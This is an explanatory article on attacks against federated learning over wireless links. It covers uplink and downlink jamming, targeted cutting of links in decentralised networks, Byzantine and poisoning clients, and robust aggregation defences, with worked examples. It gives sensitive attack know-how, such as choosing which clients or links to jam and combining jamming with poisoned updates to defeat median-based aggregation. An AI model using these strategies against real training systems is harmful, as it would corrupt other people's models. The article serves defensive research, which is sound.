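# Jamming and robust aggregation in federated learning over wireless networks

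## How federated learning uses radio links and how attackers can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on the devices that produced it, such as phones, cars or sensors. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends an update to a server. The update can be the new weights, the change in the weights, or a gradient, which records how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the algorithm that most later work builds on. Its motivating example was phones, whose photographs and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to collect.

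Such devices mostly reach the server by radio, so anyone within range can transmit on the same frequencies. Doing so deliberately to block or distort a transmission is called jamming. Attackers can also take part as clients. Federated learning is designed to keep clients' data private, so the server cannot inspect it, and a client can send an update that no honest training would produce.

### One round of training

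Training runs in rounds. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights over the downlink, the path from server to client. Each client computes the gradient on a small batch of its own examples, moves the weights a little way against it, and repeats this for some number of passes over its data. It then returns the resulting weights over the uplink, the path from client to server. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its number of training examples:

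$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is what client $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. If each client takes one step of size 0.1 and their gradients are 10, 0 and −10, they return 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The server averages these in proportion to each client's number of examples and gets 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5. Averaging the gradients first gives −5, and one step against that gradient also gives 2.5. The two procedures agree for a single local step, but their results differ when clients take many. Taking many local steps lets each client do more training per message, which was useful because McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second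 or less. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the synchronized gradient descent they compared it with.

If the third client's message never arrives, a server that averages what it has received computes 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.75. The weight goes down, although the full set of clients would have pushed it up. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses another convention, in which the server fills in a zero for a missing gradient. Here that gives 1.9, which still moves the weight in the wrong direction. The damage is this large because the clients' data differ, or are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). If the three datasets had been alike, the gradients would have been too, and losing one would have mattered little. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates, but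 put them outside the scope of their work.

### Packets, or a sum in the air

Most wireless systems are digital. Each client gets its own slot in time or frequency, and the server decodes its message separately. Whether decoding works depends largely on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR:

$$\text{SINR}=\frac{S}{J+N}$$

$S$ is the received power of the wanted signal, $J$ that of the interference and $N$ that of the noise. With a signal of 100 units, noise of 1 and no interference, the ratio $S/(J+N)$ is 100, or 20 decibels on a logarithmic scale. A jammer whose signal arrives with 99 units reduces the ratio to 1, or 0 decibels. A packet sent at a data rate chosen for 20 decibels will almost certainly fail at 0. Error-correcting codes repair some of the damage and a checksum exposes the rest, so a packet usually arrives intact or the receiver discards it. The client can resend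 a discarded packet if there is time. The server knows whose update is missing and can examine the others individually.

This separation takes up airtime. One of the image classifiers in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 weights. At four bytes per weight, that is about 6.7 megabytes, which takes roughly seven seconds to send at 1 megabyte per second. A hundred clients taking turns on one channel at that speed would need 11 minutes for a single round.

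Over-the-air aggregation avoids the queue. All clients transmit at once, as analog signals whose strength represents the numbers in their updates, and the radio waves add up on the way. As Şahin and Yang (2022), in *A Survey on Over-the-Air Computation*, point out, a server that wants only a function of the clients' values has no need to receive each value. The airtime then stops growing with the number of clients. For one number from each of $K$ clients and a server with one antenna, the received signal under attack is

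$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}h_k\,p_k\,x_k+h_J\,x_J+z$$

where $x_k$ is the client's number, $p_k$ the scaling it applies before transmission, $h_k$ the effect of the channel on strength and phase, and $z$ the receiver noise. Without the jammer's term $h_J x_J$ this is the single-antenna case of the standard model in the tutorial by Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*.

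The server wants the plain average of the $x_k$. If each client knows its own channel (engineers call this channel state information), it can cancel the channel's effect by choosing $p_k=c/h_k$, with the same constant $c$ for everyone. The server divides by $cK$ and gets

$$\hat{x}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_k+\frac{h_J\,x_J+z}{cK}$$

If the jamming is independent of the noise, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between this estimate and the true average) is $(J+N)/(cK)^2$. The error rises smoothly with the jammer's power, with no threshold separating a good update from a lost one. Because transmit power is capped, the client with the weakest channel limits how large $c$ can be, and halving that client's channel strength quadruples the error for every client.

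Suppose five clients send 1, 3, 4, 7 and 5, with $c=1$ and no noise. The server receives 20 and divides by five to get 4. If a jammer's signal adds 15, the server receives 35 and gets 7, and it can't tell from the 35 alone that anything went wrong. In the digital case, the same attacker would have blocked one or more of the five packets, and the server would have detected that they were missing. The meaning of "interference" also differs between the two cases. A digital receiver treats a second client transmitting in the same slot as interference, but over the air that transmission is part of the signal, and only the jammer and the noise distort it.

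Over-the-air aggregation is still mostly a research design. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues note that deployed protocols are designed to separate devices and decode individual packets, so introducing it would take more than a software change. It also needs closely synchronized clients that share a receiver or a coordinated group of receivers, which suits a factory floor or a vehicle platoon better than phones scattered across a country.

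### Who attacks, and what they can reach

An outsider has a transmitter but does not take part in the training. Panitsas, Ofeidis and Tassiulas (2025), in *On-Device Multimodal Federated Learning for Efficient Jamming Detection*, mention USB dongles under $20 that an attacker can configure to emit disruptive signals. The outsider can observe who transmits, when, on which frequencies and how strongly, but encryption hides the contents of digital updates. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022) explains that the jammer can attack the uplink, the downlink or both. Uplink jamming removes updates from the average, and a client that misses the downlink has only an old model to train on. If the server authenticates its clients, the outsider cannot send it a well-formed false update.

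That last protection is weaker in over-the-air aggregation, where the sum includes every signal the server receives. To add a chosen vector instead of random disturbance, the jammer would have to match the clients' timing and phase and know its own channel to the server. This is hard, but an outsider who managed it would have much the same power as a malicious client.

An insider takes part as a client, with valid credentials and possibly an excellent radio link. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or fault. The insider sees its own data and, in each round it joins, the shared model, and it can change its own contribution. Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the update to harm the model. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, while others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model err only on inputs carrying a trigger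 the attacker chose.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) ranks insider attackers by how much they control. The weakest alters its dataset before training begins and otherwise follows the protocol. A stronger attacker adapts its data in response to each new model. The next replaces local training with any code it likes, and the strongest also cheats during the aggregation step, where the protocol needs the client's cooperation. Theorists usually assume even more capable attackers. Blanchard and colleagues let Byzantine clients see everyone else's updates and collude, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows them complete knowledge of the system. A real insider on an encrypted network sees much less, but a guarantee that holds under these harsher assumptions does not depend on hiding information from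 the attacker.

The third attacker runs a jammer and also controls clients. It sees the model as a participant and can observe the radio traffic, so it can choose both what its own clients send and whose updates to block. *Coordinated Jamming and Poisoning Attack Detection and Mitigation in Wireless Federated Learning* (Barkatsa, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) treats jamming and poisoning as one coordinated attack. In the vehicle simulations in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), average accuracy was about 80% without an attack. Poisoning alone lowered it to 53% when the attacker poisoned the largest group of nodes at every opportunity. With simultaneous jamming and poisoning, the average was below 80% in every setting and fell as the jammer reached more nodes.

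Surveys tend to treat jamming and model poisoning as separate categories. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists jamming as an untargeted attack by outsiders and model poisoning as an attack by insiders. It also says that real attackers mix methods, and it describes jammers who choose key links to isolate particular nodes, so "untargeted" fits only the crudest jamming.

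Some research on jamming and federated learning uses federated learning to detect jammers. In FedJam, a system built by Panitsas and colleagues, sixteen small computers with radio receivers jointly trained a model to recognise three types of jamming from spectrum images and network statistics. It beat detectors using only one kind of input by up to 15% in accuracy. Such a detector can warn a network of jamming, but it does not help model updates get through, and its own training can be poisoned like any other. The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart by their terminology, because the model under attack in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* also classifies radio signals.

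### Rules that replace the mean

Plain averaging has no defence against a Byzantine client. In the earlier example with five clients, if the fifth is malicious and the others still send 1, 3, 4 and 7, it can make the average 10 by sending 35, because (15 + 35) / 5 = 10. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that a single client that knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted sum of the updates equal any vector it chooses. Even without that knowledge, it can ruin the round by sending an extremely large update.

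Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Yin and colleagues define two rules that work on each coordinate (each model weight) separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in every coordinate. The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. Both rules are simple, but treating coordinates separately can cancel out useful updates. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0).

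Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole update vectors. The server must assume a maximum number $f$ of Byzantine clients among the $n$ clients that send updates. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. The score uses only the nearest neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send extreme vectors to drag the overall average far away, and an accomplice could submit exactly that average and be selected. MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* in February 2026.

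The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of plain distances to all updates:

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\lVert z-w_k\rVert$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances to the updates, whereas minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean. Because the distances aren't squared, an outlier's influence depends on its direction from the median but not on how far away it is. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

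The table gives each rule's answer when the fifth client sends 100 or −100. The honest four average 3.75.

| Rule | Fifth client sends 100 | Fifth client sends −100 | Bad clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 | −17 | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 3 | fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 4.67 | 2.67 | up to the fraction cut at each end |
| Krum with f = 1 | 3 | 3 | f, provided 2f + 2 < n |
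| Geometric median | 4 | 3 | less than half the total weight |

Changing the 100 to a million moves the mean to 200,003 and leaves the other rows where they are. The attacker still has some influence, since it can choose whether the median is 3 or 4, but it cannot push it outside the range of the honest values. (Krum's answer depends on a detail. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour than Blanchard and colleagues did, and on these numbers their version selects 4.)

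Statisticians describe this with the breakdown point, the share of bad inputs at which an attacker can push a rule's output to any value. It is zero for the mean, since one bad value is enough no matter how many good ones there are. For the median it is one half, so an attacker needs three bad clients out of five to take control. No rule does better than one half, because at that point the bad clients can form a group as large and as consistent as the honest one. An attacker with a jammer can reach that share without adding bad clients. If two of five clients are bad and the attacker blocks one honest update, two of the remaining four updates are bad.

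Corrupted updates can do damage well before their share reaches the breakdown point. A bound that Pillutla and colleagues use limits the geometric median's distance from any reference point, such as the best possible model, to a multiple of the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. The multiple is about 2.7 when 20% of the weight is corrupted and 6 at 40%, and it grows without limit near 50%. Bareilles and colleagues give a lower bound for every robust rule. In the worst case, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates. For five clients, that factor is 1/3 with one bad client and 2 with two. Robust aggregation therefore protects less when honest updates differ more, as they do with non-IID data, and a careful attacker can exploit those differences.

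As usually implemented, all of these rules need the individual updates. A digital server receives them, but an over-the-air server with the same five clients receives only their sum, 115. Şahin and Yang cite a theorem of Kolmogorov by which $2K+1$ suitably designed sums are enough to compute any continuous function of $K$ values, including the median. For five clients that means eleven transmissions, compared with five to send the values separately. Pillutla and colleagues found a more practical method for the related problem of servers that see only encrypted sums. They approximate the geometric median by a few rounds of weighted averaging, in which updates far from the current estimate get less weight. This takes about three times the usual communication, and the clients have to apply the weights honestly. No method built from such averages can be robust against a client that cheats in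 the aggregation itself, which is the strongest type of corruption they consider.

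## Jamming selected clients and links

An outsider who cannot forge updates can still use jamming to control which genuine ones arrive. Averaging works fairly well when messages are lost at random, but much less well when an attacker chooses which ones are lost. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, by Yi Shi and Yalin Sagduyu, was an early attempt to measure the difference. In their simulation, blocking one client's downlink reduced the shared model's accuracy most of the way to that of random guessing, although nine other clients were still training normally.

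### One jammed client out of ten

Shi and Sagduyu simulated ten spectrum sensors, which are radio receivers that listen to a transmitter from different places and identify which of two signal formats it is using. Each sensor trained on its own 1,000 examples, which differed between sensors because distance and channel effects varied by location. The shared model was a small neural network with 14,626 parameters. In each round, the server took the plain average of the ten local models. After 100 rounds, the shared model correctly labelled 94.4% of a mixed test set, compared with about 50% for guessing.

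They then repeated the training with one client under attack throughout. Each message had its own slot, and a jammed message always failed. Interference disrupts a message at the receiver, so to block one client's uplink, an attacker must jam the server during that client's slot. To block the client's downlink, the attacker must jam the server's broadcast near that client, while the other nine clients still receive it.

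| Client | Its own model, no attack | Shared model, uplink jammed | Shared model, downlink jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 7 | 89.3% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 84.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 | 82.7% | 93.7% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.1% |

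Jamming client 8's uplink lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and jamming client 6's lowered it by 8.9. Jamming any other client's uplink lowered it by at most 4.2 points. Clients 8 and 6 were the two sensors whose own models did worst on the mixed test set. Shi and Sagduyu explain that such a client probably holds data unlike the other clients', so the others cannot make up for its absence.

Downlink jamming works differently, because the client doesn't disappear. It misses the new shared model, goes on training from its own last one, and sends the result to a server that still averages it in. A made-up example with a single weight shows why this can be worse than losing the client. Suppose nine clients have data that fit best with a weight of 2, the tenth has data that fit best with 12, and each client moves a tenth of the way towards its own best value in every round. Without an attack the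 shared weight settles at 3. With the tenth client's uplink blocked, it settles at 2. With its downlink blocked, the tenth client trains alone until it reaches 12 and then sends 12 every time. The others restart from the shared weight in each round and pull it only a little way back, so it settles where

$$w=0.9\,(0.9\,w+0.1\times 2)+0.1\times 12,$$

which gives about 7.3. Neural networks may suffer more than this, because averaging them works only while they stay similar. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks trained from different random starting points and got a model worse than either.

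The example explains why the downlink matters more, but not why client 3 matters most. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker should cut off clients with good models, since these help training converge quickly. That can't fully explain the damage, because losing client 3's updates altogether lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points. The harm must come mainly from its stale model staying in the average. A client's local accuracy also doesn't reliably predict the damage. Clients 4 and 10 have equally accurate models, yet accuracy is 68.1% when client 4 is cut off and 95.1% when client 10 is. Across the ten clients, the correlation between a client's own accuracy and the accuracy of the attacked model is 0.79 for the uplink and −0.41 for the downlink. Shi and Sagduyu defend the downlink rule by ranking the clients by local accuracy and by damage, and finding that the top groups never differ by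 more than three clients. This is weak support, because the top fives of two random rankings of ten clients differ by 2.5 on average.

Jamming client 8's downlink raised accuracy to 96.2%. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of a result near 94% is about 0.7 points, and the paper gives one figure per attack with no repeated runs, so the gain could be real or partly luck. The fall to 63.1% is far too large to be sampling error, but it comes from jamming one client in one simulated layout with synthetic signals.

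### Staying on the same target

In Shi and Sagduyu's experiments, an attacker with a fixed budget usually did more harm by jamming the same clients every round than by changing targets. Always jamming one client's downlink left accuracy at 63.1%, compared with 93.5% when the attacker changed targets and jammed up to two clients in a round, averaging one. (The paper's introduction reverses this comparison.) With twice the budget, accuracy was 60.5% for a fixed pair and 91.4% or 93.9% for changing sets. The only exception was uplink jamming with a budget of one, where changing targets did slightly more harm (90.3% accuracy, against 91.4% for a fixed target).

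This makes sense for the downlink, because a single received broadcast replaces the client's whole model and removes the drift. The same reasoning may explain why a jammer did much less damage in a variant where each attack could fail. Jamming seven clients in both directions then lowered accuracy to 76.7%, while a perfect jammer lowered it further by jamming only one client's downlink.

A practical attacker also has to find the right client early. Shi and Sagduyu's attacker overhears the clients' models for three rounds and treats a large distance from the average as a sign of low accuracy. This attack lowered accuracy to the same 63.1% on the downlink, but only to 91.4% on the uplink, where an attacker with perfect knowledge could lower it to 84.8%. Ordinary encryption would prevent the overhearing, though Shi and Sagduyu note that a sensor's radio behaviour might also reveal how good its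 model is.

### Could the server catch a stale model?

Shi and Sagduyu tested no defence, so the following is inferred from their numbers. The simplest defence would be for each client to attach the version number of the last shared model it received, and for the server to leave out anything trained on an old version. Jamming a client's downlink would then have the same effect as jamming its uplink. For client 3, accuracy would be 93.6% instead of 63.1%, and the worst case over all ten clients would improve from 63.1% to 84.8%. For client 8, however, accuracy would fall from 96.2% to 84.8%, because the server would discard a stale model that was apparently still useful.

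A less strict check could tolerate a few missed rounds. In an example in *FedAR* (2024), a server kept reusing an absent client's last update. This still helped the shared model after five missed rounds but harmed it after six. A jammed client might cause harm after fewer missed rounds, because its model keeps drifting while it trains alone.

The check also has to measure the age of the shared model a node started from. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2026) gives older models less weight, but it counts a model's age from the moment the sender generated it. If a node had received nothing for fifty rounds and still sent on time, its model would count as new.

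A robust averaging rule would need no version number. A median easily tolerates one stale model among ten, and in the one-weight example it would be 2. But Krum rejects updates on much the same grounds that Shi and Sagduyu's attacker uses to find valuable uplinks, which is to pick the models farthest from the average. With data this uneven, such a rule might discard client 8's honest updates in every round and lower the model's accuracy by up to 9.6 points with no jammer present. The margin for error also shrinks if the attacker cuts off several clients, or poisons some updates while blocking honest ones.

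### Later experiments with a server

Random faults show the same difference between uploads and downloads, on a smaller scale. In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a weed classifier on real images from three farm sites and made uploads or downloads fail at random. Failed downloads reduced performance more than failed uploads at every site, but a client's failed uploads reduced it by less than four points, and failed downloads led to similar conclusions. A client that sometimes receives the server's updates has little time to drift, so these mild losses do not contradict the 63.1%, though they do not reproduce it either.

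*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the choice of uplink matters, with an attack that doesn't require overhearing models. The attacker joins the training as a client, so it receives every shared model, and it observes which other clients take part in each round. Whenever the shared model gets better at recognising a chosen class, the attacker gives some credit to every client in that round. After about 30 rounds, it blocks the clients with the most credit. In a text-classification task with 60 clients, 15 of which held examples of the chosen class, blocking five clients this way cut accuracy on that class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five random clients left it at 54%. The attack worked even with encrypted updates. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point on average across the tasks, so a server that monitored only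 that figure could easily miss the attack.

Severi and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server runs the same credit calculation and invites the most useful clients twice as often. In the case they highlight, the attack cut accuracy on the class from 87% to 17%, and the defence raised it to 96%. The defence doesn't help if the jammer blocks all of the useful clients, since inviting them more often then has no effect.

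Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, tested the attack on a real 5G network with three clients, jamming one client's uplink. Because the server waited for every client, jamming lengthened rounds from 44 to 243 seconds for one type of neural network and from 26 to 195 seconds for another, but changed final accuracy by at most 1.3 points. When they let the server update the model without waiting, stale and partial updates entered the average. In one run, the model's error kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped.

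Using only unencrypted scheduling messages, Shuvo and colleagues also matched all eight temporary identifiers in a testbed recording to the right three devices. This suggests that an attacker can follow the same client from round to round, even though a 5G network changes its phones' identifiers. They jammed only uplinks, however, so persistent jamming of one client's downlink has still not been tested on real radios.

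### Cutting links in a network without a server

In networks where no server is within reach of every node, each node trains on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours, averages the models it has, and trains again. A model's influence spreads one hop per round. If four nodes form a line A–B–C–D and a jammer cuts the link between B and C, A and B never learn anything from C and D. If a fourth link joins D to A, the same cut only lengthens the path from C to B from one hop to three. An attacker therefore does best by cutting links that have no alternative path.

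Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, tested this with the same signal-classification task and neural network. Their attacker first targets a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose loss splits the network, then uses any remaining budget on links to nodes with few neighbours. A version that needs less computation chooses links only by the number of neighbours and performed about equally well. In a random network of 20 nodes, the attacker could jam roughly a quarter of the links.

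Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of jammer. One had unlimited range and blocked any ten links in both directions. The other consisted of two transmitters with limited range, which blocked 20 one-way links into nearby nodes.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst node | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94% | 94.00% | 497 |
| Random, unlimited range | 94.76% | 54.70% | 641 |
| Targeted, unlimited range | 89.68% | 54.70% | 571 |
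| Random, limited range | 93.04% | 87.50% | 842 |
| Targeted, limited range | 76.77% | 51.10% | 1,000 or more |
| All links jammed | 71.95% | 50.00% | 1,000 or more |

Random jamming with unlimited range barely changed the average accuracy, yet at least one node ended up close to guessing. If both figures come from the same round, the other 19 nodes must have averaged about 96.9%, which is higher than the whole network's average without an attack. As with client 8, either the weak node had been lowering the others' accuracy or results vary noticeably between runs.

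The limited-range jammers did more harm because they did not waste effort jamming both directions of a link. Blocking reception is enough to stop a node from learning. Another reason, which Shi and colleagues do not discuss, may be that a node that can send but not receive keeps sending its neighbours a stale model, as a client does under downlink jamming.

The targeting rule does not always do more damage than random jamming. In a line of five nodes, where the attacker with unlimited range could cut two links, random jamming lowered average accuracy to 71.66%, while the targeted attack lowered it only to 78.28%. The targeted attack cuts off the two end nodes and leaves the middle three connected, but the most damaging split depends on which nodes hold which data.

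Random, temporary losses did not lower average accuracy in the earlier *Federated Learning for Distributed Spectrum Sensing in NextG Communication Networks* (2022), even when nodes lost up to half of all models. Every link still worked in some rounds, so the network was never permanently split.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* extended the attack to 100 simulated vehicles whose connections changed as they moved. Cutting the incoming links of the 40 best-performing vehicles lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8%, and cutting off 50 lowered it to 74.1%. The worst vehicle's accuracy was 68.0% with 40 vehicles cut off and 56.0% with 50. Without an attack, vehicles in larger connected groups also had more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.58. The jamming results also suggest that connections improve accuracy, which the correlation alone would not show.

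### Getting the models through

Retransmission is the defense that follows most directly from these results. If one received broadcast undoes a client's drift, the server doesn't have to reach every client in every round. It can ask clients to confirm that they received the shared model and keep resending it to those that did not. A client that knows it missed a broadcast could also hold back its own update.

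Resending matters all the more because models span many packets. At four bytes per parameter, even the 14,626-parameter network fills about 42 packets of 1,400 bytes. If each packet has a 10% chance of loss, all 42 arrive only about 1% of the time. In Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's simulations with a larger network, nodes that discarded incomplete models never received a complete one, and accuracy stuck at about 30%. Their method accepts partial models, fills the gaps with the receiver's values and gives weak links more weight. Its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points as packet loss rose from 10% to 50%. However, a persistent jammer tries to block a link completely, and no weighting can help with a link that delivers nothing.

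Resending lost packets also has a limit. *Surviving the Edge* (2026) tested a standard internet protocol that does this and found that packet loss below 30% did not affect training. Between 30% and 50% loss, training time rose by 220%, and above 50%, training failed. The operator has to choose between waiting for a jammed client, as in the slow rounds on the 5G testbed, and going on without its data.

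When a link is jammed, the model can be sent by another path. *Robust Federated Learning with Connectivity Failures* (2022) has clients relay updates for one another when links to the server fail, and *Route-and-Aggregate Decentralized Federated Learning Under Communication Errors* (2025) combines routing with averaging in networks without a server. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention systems with fallback channels that bypass jammed links. A relay helps when the jammer is near the server and the client can still reach a neighbour. It helps much less when the jammer is next to the client and blocks reception, because a strong enough signal there drowns out every sender on that frequency. The client then needs another frequency, or an antenna that suppresses signals from the jammer's direction.

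For the same reason, extra links protect a node only if one jammer can't block them all. They help most where there are few other links, since an attacker can disconnect a node with one neighbour by cutting one link but must cut four to disconnect a node with four neighbours. A network's operator could use the minimum-cut calculation that Shi and colleagues wrote for the attacker to find where to add links.

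## Blocking honest updates while poisoning the model

When an attacker runs malicious clients and also jams honest ones, each blocked update removes useful data from the average and increases the malicious share of the updates the server receives.

With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, and $j$ honest updates blocked, the malicious share is

$$\frac{f}{n-j}.$$

A median loses its guarantee when half of the received updates are malicious, which happens once the attacker blocks $j = n-2f$ honest updates. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the attacker has to block 12 of the 16 honest updates, leaving four honest and four malicious. With 6 malicious clients, blocking 8 is enough. Krum needs more than $2f+2$ updates, so it loses its guarantee after 10 blocked updates in the first case and 6 in the second.

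Blocking an honest update or adding a fake client reduces the margin of honest over malicious updates by one. Taking over an honest client reduces it by two, so six takeovers would have the same effect as the twelve blocked updates. Which is easier depends on the network. If all clients upload to one access point, a jammer beside it can interfere with every uplink. Severi and colleagues point out that a jammer has to be near its targets, so clients scattered across a country are much harder to block.

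A trimmed mean can fail after far fewer blocked updates than the median. With 20 clients, a server that discards 20% of the values at each end removes four from each, which is enough to handle at most four malicious clients. If jamming blocks one honest update, 20% of the remaining 19 is 3.8. A server that rounds down then discards only three values at each end, so one malicious value can stay in the average. If the server instead always discards four values at each end, however many updates arrive, the trimmed mean tolerates as many blocked updates as the median.

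The attacker also chooses which honest updates to block. Suppose nine honest clients send the numbers 1 to 9, and the attacker can add two updates of −1,000.

| What the attacker does | What the server receives | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Adds two false updates | −1,000 twice, 1 to 9 | 4 |
| Blocks the two highest | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| Adds two, blocks the two highest | −1,000 twice, 1 to 7 | 3 |
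| Adds two, blocks the six highest | −1,000 twice, 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Adds two, blocks the seven highest | −1,000 twice, 1 and 2 | −499.5 |

The guarantee holds until the seventh blocked update, as the formula predicts for 11 clients with 2 malicious. By then it offers little protection, because the attacker has already pulled the median down to the lowest honest value. Su, Xu and Yang (2023) also distinguish false updates from selective blocking in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*. Selective blocking biases the sample of honest updates, while false updates do not.

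The lower bound by Bareilles and colleagues shows the same effect for every robust rule. When $j$ honest updates are blocked, the factor $f/(n-2f)$ becomes $f/(n-j-2f)$. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the factor rises from 1/3 to 1 after eight blocked updates and to 4 after eleven.

### Random selection helps the attacker

Many servers invite only a few clients per round, so the share of malicious clients varies by chance. In *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*, Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and picked ten at random each round. Malicious clients occasionally made up more than 50% of those picked, and accuracy then fell substantially under both the median and the trimmed mean.

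At least five of the ten invited clients are malicious in about 14% of rounds. If a jammer blocks two honest updates in every round, only eight arrive, and the attacker needs just four malicious updates to make up half of them, which happens in about 35% of rounds. The attacker knows which of its own clients the server has invited, so it can jam only in the rounds where blocking a few updates will bring its share to half.

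The server has two ways to keep a jammer from steering the training, although the jammer can still stop it. If the server assumes at most four malicious clients, it can refuse to change the model unless at least nine updates arrive. Alternatively, it can count each missing update as "no change". If 12 of 20 updates are missing, the median is then zero whatever the other eight clients send.

### Defending against both attacks together

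The malicious nodes studied by Barkatsa and colleagues disrupt honest transmissions to the server while sending poisoned updates of their own. The defence alternates between robust aggregation, which reduces the influence of poisoned updates, and power control, which helps honest updates arrive.

The aggregation step weights each update by a contribution index inspired by the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among members of a team. A client's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model when that client joins, taken over every order in which the clients could join one at a time. Calculating it exactly for 20 clients requires the performance of 1,048,576 different groups. Barkatsa and colleagues' index takes polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly with the number of clients.

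Power control uses a Bayesian game, in which each node has only probabilities for which other nodes are malicious. The game rewards honest and malicious nodes alike for getting their models to the server with little power and time. In simulations, Barkatsa and colleagues found that the two mechanisms were effective both separately and together, and that they balanced accuracy, time and energy well compared with earlier methods.

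Modeling the attacker as a player that weighs jamming against saving energy and sending its own update suits a compromised, battery-powered sensor better than a separate jammer on mains power. Such a jammer has little reason to save energy, and it needs no slot for an update because its accomplices send those.

### Attackers who only drop updates

Selective blocking does damage even without poisoned updates. *DROPFL* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who controls the upload channels of some clients but can't alter what they send. In the weaker version, the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule and blocks these clients' uploads every time, or blocks them at random so that the losses look like ordinary faults. In the stronger version, the attacker reads the clients' updates, estimates their Shapley values and blocks the most valuable first.

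The tests used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell as the attacker controlled more clients or blocked them more often, and on MNIST the model took more rounds to reach 90%. The damage grew as the clients' data became less alike. In one strongly non-IID setting, the value-based attack lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. Qian and colleagues also attacked FedProx and q-FedAvg, two algorithms designed to handle differences between clients, and concluded that both need to be more robust to dropout, but they did not propose a defence.

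A loss of 3.3 points is modest, and one reason may be that the Shapley value doesn't always identify the best clients to jam. Suppose a model scores 50% with no clients. Clients A and B hold the same data, which add 20 points whether one or both take part, and client C holds different data that always add 10. All three have a Shapley value of 10, because the 20 points are split evenly between A and B. Yet blocking A alone doesn't change the score, while blocking C lowers it by 10 points, so a jammer should look for clients whose contributions the others can't replace.

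Overall accuracy also hides damage to a single class. Severi and colleagues' attacker blocked the clients that contributed most to one chosen class, and did far more harm when measured by accuracy on that class. After watching encrypted traffic for 70 rounds, this attacker had identified an average of 11.75 of the 15 clients that held the class in DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts. In EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker found 7 of 15. Random guessing would find about four in DBPedia and two in EMNIST. An attacker who could read every client's model found all 15 in DBPedia within 20 rounds. Even one who could observe only 20 of 60 clients cut accuracy on the class by about 44% of its original value on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

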